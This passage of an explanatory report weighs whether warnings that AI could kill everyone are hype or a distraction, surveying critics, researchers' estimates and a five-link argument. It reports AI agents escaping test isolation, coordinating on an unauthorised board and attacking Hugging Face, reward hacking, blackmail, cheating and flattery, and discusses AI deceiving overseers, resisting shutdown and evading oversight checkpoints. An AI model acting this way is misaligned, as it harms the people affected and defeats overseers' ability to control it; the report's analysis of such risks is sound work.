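# Is the claim that AI could kill everyone hype that distracts from social problems?

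## What the warning says, and what its critics say is wrong with it

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) make what this report calls the extinction claim, which is that AI could kill every human being and that the chance of this is large enough to act on. Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many critics call the warning hype, meaning that they think it exaggerates what AI can do and that people spread it because it serves them. Often the same critics call it a distraction, because they think it draws attention, money and lawmaking away from present harms, the damage already done by AI systems or by the firms and states that use them. Examples of present harms are biased decisions in housing or health care, surveillance, labour exploitation and deepfakes (fabricated images or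 recordings of real people).

Those who make the extinction claim usually describe two routes. The first is misuse, in which AI gives someone who wants to do harm on a vast scale the skill they lack. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives biological weapons, cyberattacks and the crippling of infrastructure as the usual examples. The second is loss of control, which begins with misalignment, when an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Engineers can notice and fix this in a weak system. The worry is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, because it might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown. In the version researchers fear most, AI improves AI faster than humans can understand or contain the process.

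People in the field state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, so their figures can refer to different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave Axios a figure of 25 per cent for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects humans to lose control permanently if somebody builds superintelligence without better safeguards, and then "most people could die". Because he says most people rather than everyone, a critic who refutes the extinction claim still has to answer his.

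### How the quarrel began

The fear that AI could kill everyone is much older than chatbots. An essay in Prospect traces it back through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The current dispute dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that the letter also angered researchers who worked on the social risks of AI, and who thought the signatories were focused on speculative dangers while the industry did real damage.

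The Statement on AI Risk, hosted by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, followed on 30 May. In a single sentence, its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, the researcher who proposed the format, wanted a text short enough for people of different views to sign. As a result, the statement contains no mechanism, probability, date or policy, and critics had to make their own, differing guesses about the argument behind it.

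Timnit Gebru had made her objection a week earlier. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that talk of models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". Her point is that treating the machine as the danger shifts blame away from the people who designed it, sold it and profited from it. After the Statement appeared, she added that some of those giving the warning had themselves invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

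The fullest early version of the charge is Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They write that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They argue that language models produce fluent text without understanding it, so stories about all-powerful machines have no basis. They accuse company labs of backing such stories with research that outsiders cannot check. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, could solve problems absent from its training data, but the company would not let anyone see the data. They also complain that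 the White House, after meeting AI executives in the summer of 2023, settled for voluntary, unenforceable promises.

The complaint about secret data is as strong as when it was made. But the view of AI as a text generator whose output people over-interpret is harder to defend in 2026, after OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code. An attack like that may do much the same damage whether or not the models "understand" anything.

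*Nature* sided with the critics in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, had already replied to this sort of objection on the day of the Statement. He said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who had helped gather the signatures, gave a more interesting reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which TIME published. They first point out that most signatories were academics with no job in industry. Their main argument is that present harms and the risk of extinction share two causes. The first is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. They cite an American health system's algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but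 measured need by past spending. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The second cause is competitive pressure with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan conclude that independent audits, public oversight of computing power and human control over critical decisions would help with both problems.

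They concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. This matters because problems with the same cause may need different remedies. Auditing a welfare algorithm for discrimination will not show whether a future system would resist shutdown, and researchers cannot spend the same hours testing for both.

Bristow and colleagues think that describing the debate as two camps, one for "ethics" and one for "safety", is part of the problem. They find wide agreement between the two sides, which both distrust the companies, want regulation and worry about competition outpacing accountability. They think the root disagreement is about how likely it is that an AI could escape all human control. Safety researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build an AI that could, while their critics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference explains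 much of the rest of the dispute, including how far each side trusts the other's good faith.

### September 2026

The argument reached the general public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that their own staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told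 Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that it would have to.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within a day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both men also said that current models pose no extinction threat. International Business Times reported this in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, but it got less attention than the rest of what they said. Coxon's "end of the decade" is 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.

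Axios counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post by 9 September. Some readers took Hubinger's reply for calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of two trillion dollars. Others in the field backed Hubinger. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees at AI developers were generally more worried.

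The pushback started the same week. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, spoke of a "doom loop". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, told Business Insider that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for actually killing all humans. In Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he drew a useful line: Coxon can testify to what people inside the labs think, but some of what he predicts lies outside his expertise. (The title of that piece goes on "by 2030", so its target is Coxon's date. An argument against 2030 leaves Hubinger's figure where it was.)

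In a WIRED interview quoted by Salon, Gebru said the "really existential" matters were AI-powered weapons already used in wars and a climate catastrophe that the tech companies could worsen. She added that bosses were using AI as an excuse to get rid of workers. In her opinion, the "machine-god narrative" was "meant to distract us from these".

On Saturday 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Two days later President Trump published six posts against the alarm. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote in one that RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reproduces, and he likened the fear of AI to the investigations into his links with Russia and to "the Global Warming Scam". As quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he described the hoax as AI's destruction of humanity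 "and all other things bad", which is broader than most summaries and on a plain reading includes present harms. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that the President meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had been making similar claims for some time. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" and, with his podcast co-hosts, suggested that the latest wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop".

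Critics on the left published their own case in the same weeks, on largely different grounds from Trump's. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that most predictions by AI insiders have been wrong and that a job in the industry makes a commentator less reliable. Branko Marcetic wrote in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, because AI is wreaking havoc now. In November, writers who favour technology and distrust apocalyptic talk in general made a different case in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They doubted that AI agents act of their own volition, but granted that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". Gebru, who received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, widened her complaint in a CNN interview reported in Fakti.bg's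 *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. She said that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and talk of rivalry with China both draw attention away from discrimination and corporate power.

### Six claims in one

Hanna and Bender make at least five separate claims on a single magazine page: AI cannot do what the alarmists fear, companies use the fear to their advantage, the fear misdirects regulators' attention, the experts behind it rely on junk science, and policy should put other things first. Gebru adds a sixth, that the danger comes from what people do to each other with AI, which makes it social rather than existential.

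Many people accept some of these claims and reject others. Marcus thinks the extinction story is absurd and that constant talk of it has made matters worse, yet he defended Coxon against what he called lies and character assassination. By contrast, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* that nobody can trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them about the danger. Trump shares the critics' conclusion but contradicts their account of the motive. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and if the rules would do that, the firms are not asking for them out of greed.

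Whether the warning is exaggerated depends on how fast AI systems gain abilities, whether tests and incidents show any of the steps that loss of control requires, and whether anybody can describe a workable path from loss of control to the death of everyone. Critics who call it exaggerated also need to give their own estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent is ten times too high still believes there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and few people would board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

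Critics who call the warning self-serving need evidence of what the speakers stand to gain, whether they said the same before they had a stake, and whether people without a stake agree. One suspected gain is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. Another is free advertising, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. None of this can show that the warning is false. A bad motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it is irrelevant once the claim has been checked.

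Critics who say that warnings of extinction distract from social problems are claiming that more attention to one problem causes less attention to another, which they call crowding out. Testing this requires a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings. Researchers can run experiments in which some people read about extinction and others do not, then ask both groups how much they care about bias or job loss. They can also count news stories, grants and laws before and after a burst of alarm. A large number of articles about extinction would not by itself show crowding out, because total coverage of AI may have grown. Gebru's phrase "meant to distract" also implies intent, which would need evidence of what the speakers were trying to do.

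Knowing whether a warning is true gives us almost no information about whether it distracts from other problems. Suppose a geologist correctly warns a town that the volcano above it may erupt. The council takes its inspectors off the lead water pipes to draw up evacuation maps, so children go on drinking lead. In the next valley, another geologist misreads his instruments and gives a false warning. That town spends an afternoon on a drill and still replaces its pipes on schedule.

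The claim that AI's dangers are social and not existential is partly about what those words mean. Gebru herself calls autonomous weapons existential, although humans build them and order their use, so she cannot mean that a danger with social causes is always limited. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test case, because they are a product of politics and might also threaten everyone. We need evidence about whether harms that begin with human institutions have an upper limit or can grow until they affect everyone.

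Critics of the experts point to their record. The Prospect essay recalls that some early AI researchers expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades, and that no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. This criticism is fair, but a full assessment would also count the forecasts that proved too cautious and examine whether skill at building AI carries over to predicting its effects on the world. In the same essay, Bender worries that journalists treat industry insiders as the authorities, whether they are enthusiastic or afraid, and put everyone else in the "sceptics box". Surveys that include people other than the famous names are relevant to her complaint.

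Even if both sides agreed on everything else, critics could still say the priority is wrong. Two people might accept the same probability of extinction and the same count of wrongful arrests and still divide a budget differently. Evidence could help settle part of their dispute, such as how much an extra million dollars would reduce either problem. The rest is moral, and no measurement of AI systems will resolve it. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety side with utilitarian values, which weigh the interests of the greatest number of people and include future generations, and its critics with the view that those who carry the heaviest burdens now should be helped first.

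## How far the evidence supports the claim

A warning is hype only if it goes further than its evidence, so the evidence has to come first. The loss-of-control version of the extinction claim is a chain of five links. Somebody builds AI systems far more capable than people. Some of those systems pursue goals that nobody intended. They gain the means to override people, and nobody stops them. Then everyone dies. If any link fails, the death of everyone does not follow, at least by this route. (Misuse needs a shorter chain, because a human being supplies the motive.)

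The best-known recent case for the whole chain is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2010s, and his colleague Nate Soares. They go much further than the Statement on AI Risk, claiming that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill every person on Earth. Sceptics have directed much of their writing at this book, but they often dispute the certainty in its title, so someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could agree with many of their objections.

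### Systems more capable than people

Fewer people than before dispute that AI could become superintelligent. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's reviewer rejects the conclusion of the book under review but thinks people who dismiss superintelligence as too far off are "too complacent". Marcus says machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually.

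Some of the evidence comes from ordinary work. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) instead of writing code. The scientific achievements are harder to judge. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, describes two. OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician who had worked on it with OpenAI's tools more or less accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied this, but could not rule out that data from his group's use had helped improve its models. Anthropic said its model Claude had found a new enzyme system, and a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had found the pattern first and shown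 it to Claude. Anthropic answered that it does not train Claude on users' conversations. These disputes leave it unclear how much of the work the models did, but they hardly suggest that the models are weak.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more basic objection. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to machines and ends in omniscience. He argues that any real intelligence is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only know what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any normal sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point machines will pass humans. That reply is good enough for this link in the argument, but Pinker's point about experiments matters again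 for the question of what a very clever system could physically do.

### Goals that nobody intended

The theory is older than chatbots. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, it will be helped by staying switched on, acquiring resources, becoming smarter and keeping its goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, the system has a reason to resist, even without malice.

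Yudkowsky and Soares go further and compare training an AI to evolution. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that the preferences of a mature AI will likewise be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

The sharpest attack on this is Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment offers fiction in place of research, including a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary AI called Mink. They did find six real cases in the online appendix:

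- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became a flatterer after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that this behavior is rare and not alien. Blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, which a system could easily pick up from human text. They are right about that, and it counts against the book's theory of alien minds. It weakens the second link much less, because the goals only have to be ones that nobody intended. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous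 too.

They also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only act on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain. Engineers train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection directly, a little at a time, to bring the network's output closer to what they want. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like raising a child. Someone brought up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

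Barnett and colleagues' larger complaint is that the theory can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour tells us little about what a chatbot wants, because its makers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. But we know from long experience that co-workers almost never poison each other, and nobody has any experience of minds much cleverer than ours. Other commenters defended the book by saying that some dangerous behaviour cannot appear until a system is capable of it. This is true, but if good behaviour in weak systems is never evidence of safety, people who believe the theory should say at what level of ability the bad behaviour ought to start, so that others can check.

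### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 provided some new evidence for the argument. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). According to Singal, OpenAI had noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

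METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

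In another such case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The attack is good evidence for a modest version of the second link. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, but hundreds of them did so in pursuit of a narrow aim that came from the test itself. The attack is also relevant to the third and fourth links, because the agents got out of their enclosure, worked together and went unnoticed for days. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks were the ones with precedents. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The agents' interest in the scoring program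 fits reward hacking well and does not fit a hidden wish to be rid of humanity. But in the same essay, Barnett and colleagues also found it reassuring that language models had become much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and that trend is less reassuring after July.

The attack provides almost no evidence about the last link. The agents hurt no one physically, and no one has reported that they tried to. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The columnist in the Los Angeles Times adds that OpenAI had disabled guardrails that would have prevented the attack, to see what would happen. In the same column, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing the agents as rogues that escape from cages and scheme. She blames the people who failed to build a safe test.

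Mitchell is right about blame. But a careless test is the kind of thing the second and fourth links predict, and Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in coordinated by 700 programs, whether or not we use the word "scheme."

### The means to override people

The reviewer in Understanding AI thinks the weakest step in the book's argument is the claim that a superhuman system would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change to take months rather than decades. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and could then design custom life forms. Pinker's objection has force here, because however fast a system can reason about a cell, it still has to wait for real cells to grow to test its conclusions. A good enough theory may need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many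 fewer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed a broader version of this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world only as fast as institutions can adapt. They call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, which still allows it to be important. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally whole industries reorganise around them. The last stage is slow. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories. Adoption tends to be slower still where mistakes could kill people, since regulators and customers want proof of reliability before they hand over control.

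Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's ability from its power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. They apply this distinction to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. They argue that a machine that took instructions so literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with a large one. In the meantime, people can limit its permissions, monitor it and install cut-outs that halt it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund efforts to make society resilient to attacks from any source, and they distrust policies that try to restrict AI to a few people or organizations.

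The paperclip argument works very well against a stupid machine, but less well against one that understands what its overseers want to see and behaves that way until it is powerful enough to stop. The argument about slow adoption applies to a hospital or a bank deciding whether to use AI, but not to AI that acts without permission, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people and break into networks without anybody granting it access. But a system can do all of these through a computer, while mines, power stations and laboratories still need physical work, nearly all of which is done by people for now. This is the best reason to expect the third link to be slow.

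### Whether anybody would stop them

Many sceptics accept for the sake of argument that a dangerous superintelligence is possible and say that people would have plenty of chances to prevent it. Pinker's version, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, is the shortest. The way to deal with an evil, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a fuller version in the magazine Noema in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and so would want to keep people alive, much as people need plants that make oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would free it from that dependence, and humanity would have to take many decisions before it got there. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not simply notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since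 said that AI does pose an existential risk, mostly through misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues turn these remarks into a formal argument with five checkpoints. People can refuse to build the system, keep control of the resources it needs, choose not to automate the whole economy, deny the system access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down. If people can intervene at each checkpoint, they can prevent the catastrophe.

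They think four of the five protections are weak because they come after the superintelligence exists. It could hack into a weapons facility, copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would wreck them. They have more hope for the fifth, deciding not to build it, but that depends on people recognising the danger in time and on every developer holding back. New abilities often appear in AI models without warning, and competition rewards developers who play down the risk. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for.

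Much of their case against the later checkpoints follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a system that beats humans at persuasion and hacking will get past human guards. The real disagreement is whether such a system would arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

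Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a gap. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to switch off but cannot take over the world. They argue that AI systems will likewise pass through a stage where they can resist control in some situations but not others, and that people will learn from the failures, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you were trying to enslave dragons, their growing up slowly would not protect you, because once mature they would act together to kill you. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

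I think Barnett and colleagues have the better argument about speed, but they do not fully answer a point made in the dragons paper. Practice on weak systems helps only if strong ones fail in similar ways. A system that has learned to recognise tests could pass all of them, and its overseers would then draw the wrong lesson from that practice.

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. OpenAI did not notice the July attack while it was happening, which weakens the case for relying on people to notice such attacks. In September, though, the company shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In this case a safety check worked, despite the commercial cost of acting on it. But a model withheld from the public may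 still run inside the company, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### From losing control to the death of everyone

Those who warn of extinction give the last link the least attention. RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied it in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Then they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since some people would survive it.

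The team looked at three ways an AI might kill everyone, including nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter (cooling that soot from burning cities might cause) would most likely leave survivors.

The team found that disease could come closer to killing everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100 per cent, and that an AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves once they saw the danger, and kill them in some other way.

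Most worryingly, the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles, but these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The amount needed is less than the weight of plastic that factories make each year, although an AI would have to produce it without international monitors noticing.

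Vermeer says an AI would need four things to kill everyone, and would fail without all of them. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

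The RAND study is a strange one to cite against the extinction claim, though people do. The Los Angeles Times column acknowledges that the RAND team found the threats could not be ruled out, but adds that the team "thought they probably should be". Vermeer's own article is less dismissive. His team set out to show that no extinction scenario exists and ended up with two that they could not exclude. But he rejects predictions of extinction as "prophecies", because they all rest on assumptions that nobody can test, and he opposes shutting AI development down over such an uncertain danger.

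Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that RAND's team pictured the wrong situation. It says that once an AI has taken control, it could easily kill a population even with simple technology, as past genocides have shown, and would have no need to hurry. This is a serious objection to RAND's reliance on survivors in remote places, because people who could outlast a plague there could not outlast an AI with unlimited time. But the perpetrators of those genocides had many people helping them, so an AI would need either human accomplices or a great many robots. The objection also assumes that humanity has already lost, so it moves the difficulty back to the third and fourth links.

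A second problem with Vermeer's list is that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think an AI would adopt extinction as an objective. They expect it to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes such a case. Robots take over nearly all paid work, gain legal rights and votes, and buy most of what the economy produces. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve, although nobody planned it. RAND found that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but it examined only weapons, disease and climate.

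Critch and Tsimerman wrote their paper to answer people who ask "But how?". They sort every possible case by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. In one story, automated armies following rigid rules of retaliation escalate a border incident into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff. The stories show that the routes are varied, but not how likely any of them is. The stories also cover the death of "all or almost all" humans, an easier standard to meet than RAND's.

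Marcus finds all attempts to explain how AI would kill everyone feeble. In his post of 10 September, he argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He has never seen anyone do so with sophistication. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best attempt, but he calls that part of the book weak and unconvincing. In his view, its authors underrate human beings and know nothing about how war works.

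Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. That is a fair reply to a demand for exact details, but a chess player can see the whole board, both sides start with equal forces, and nobody has to build the pieces. In a war against eight billion people, an AI would start with almost no forces of its own. Marcus has found a real weakness in the case for certainty, but he has not shown that extinction is impossible, and two of the RAND team's three scenarios would not look much like a war.

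### The arithmetic of a chain

Since all five links have to hold, it is tempting to give each one a probability and multiply:

P(extinction) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each link has a probability of 0.5, the result is about 3 per cent. At 0.8 each, it is about 33 per cent. So if one person considers each step a coin toss and another considers each step probable, their final estimates can differ more than tenfold. For the result to exceed 50 per cent, the links have to average about 0.87.

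Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier links have already happened. People rarely estimate them that way, and the error can be large. Suppose there are five links, and you give even odds to AI being hard or easy to control. Each link has a probability of 0.9 in the hard case and 0.1 in the easy case. You would therefore give any single link a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five would give you 3 per cent. But all five links happen 59 per cent of the time in the hard case and almost never in the easy one, so the correct probability is about 30 per cent. The multiplication treats the links as independent, but if the first one happened, you would probably be in the hard case, where the others are likely too.

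One link can also make another less likely. A frightening incident at the second link may cause governments to act at the fourth. If all five links have a probability of 0.5, the combined probability is about 3 per cent. If a public scare cuts the chance that nobody intervenes to 0.1, the combined probability falls to about 0.6 per cent.

The number of steps is also a choice. If you divide the same story into twenty steps and give each a generous probability of 0.9, the result is only 12 per cent. A sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely this way, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to alarm people can instead leave out a step, such as the need to keep the power stations running afterwards.

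Finally, there may be several chains of events that lead to extinction. Five independent chains with a 3 per cent chance each would give a total of about 15 per cent. But the chains that people describe are seldom independent. At least three of Critch and Tsimerman's stories need robots that can mine and manufacture without human help, so if such robots take a century to arrive, none of the three could happen before then. Multiplying the probabilities along a single chain can therefore give an estimate that is far too low or far too high, and I would not trust anybody's to within a factor of ten.

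### "Could", "probably will" and "by 2030"

People who argue about extinction often defend one of these claims and attack another. The evidence that AI could kill everyone is reasonably good. AI systems are improving quickly, they have already done serious things that their makers did not intend, and a sceptical team that looked for a physical way to kill everyone found two that it could not rule out. The evidence does not support calling this claim hype.

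The claim that AI probably will kill everyone is harder to support than the claim that it could. It requires high confidence in every step of the argument, including how much power a clever system could gain over the physical world and whether it could kill the last survivors. There are arguments on those points but very little data. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares can't support the certainty in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

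The "by 2030" version of the claim is weaker still, because it adds a deadline to every step. Within about four years, somebody would have to build the superintelligence, it would have to escape control, and it would need machines able to maintain its power supply and chips once the people who do that now were dead. Marcus's case is strongest here. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", but he does not rule out that they might later.

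The probability also depends on the date. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 per cent over ten years. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk would come to about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. It would be lower if the systems kept getting stronger, because most of the danger would then come late. Someone could therefore be 96 per cent sure that humanity will survive until 2031 and still agree with him.

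## Whether the speakers' interests count against what they say

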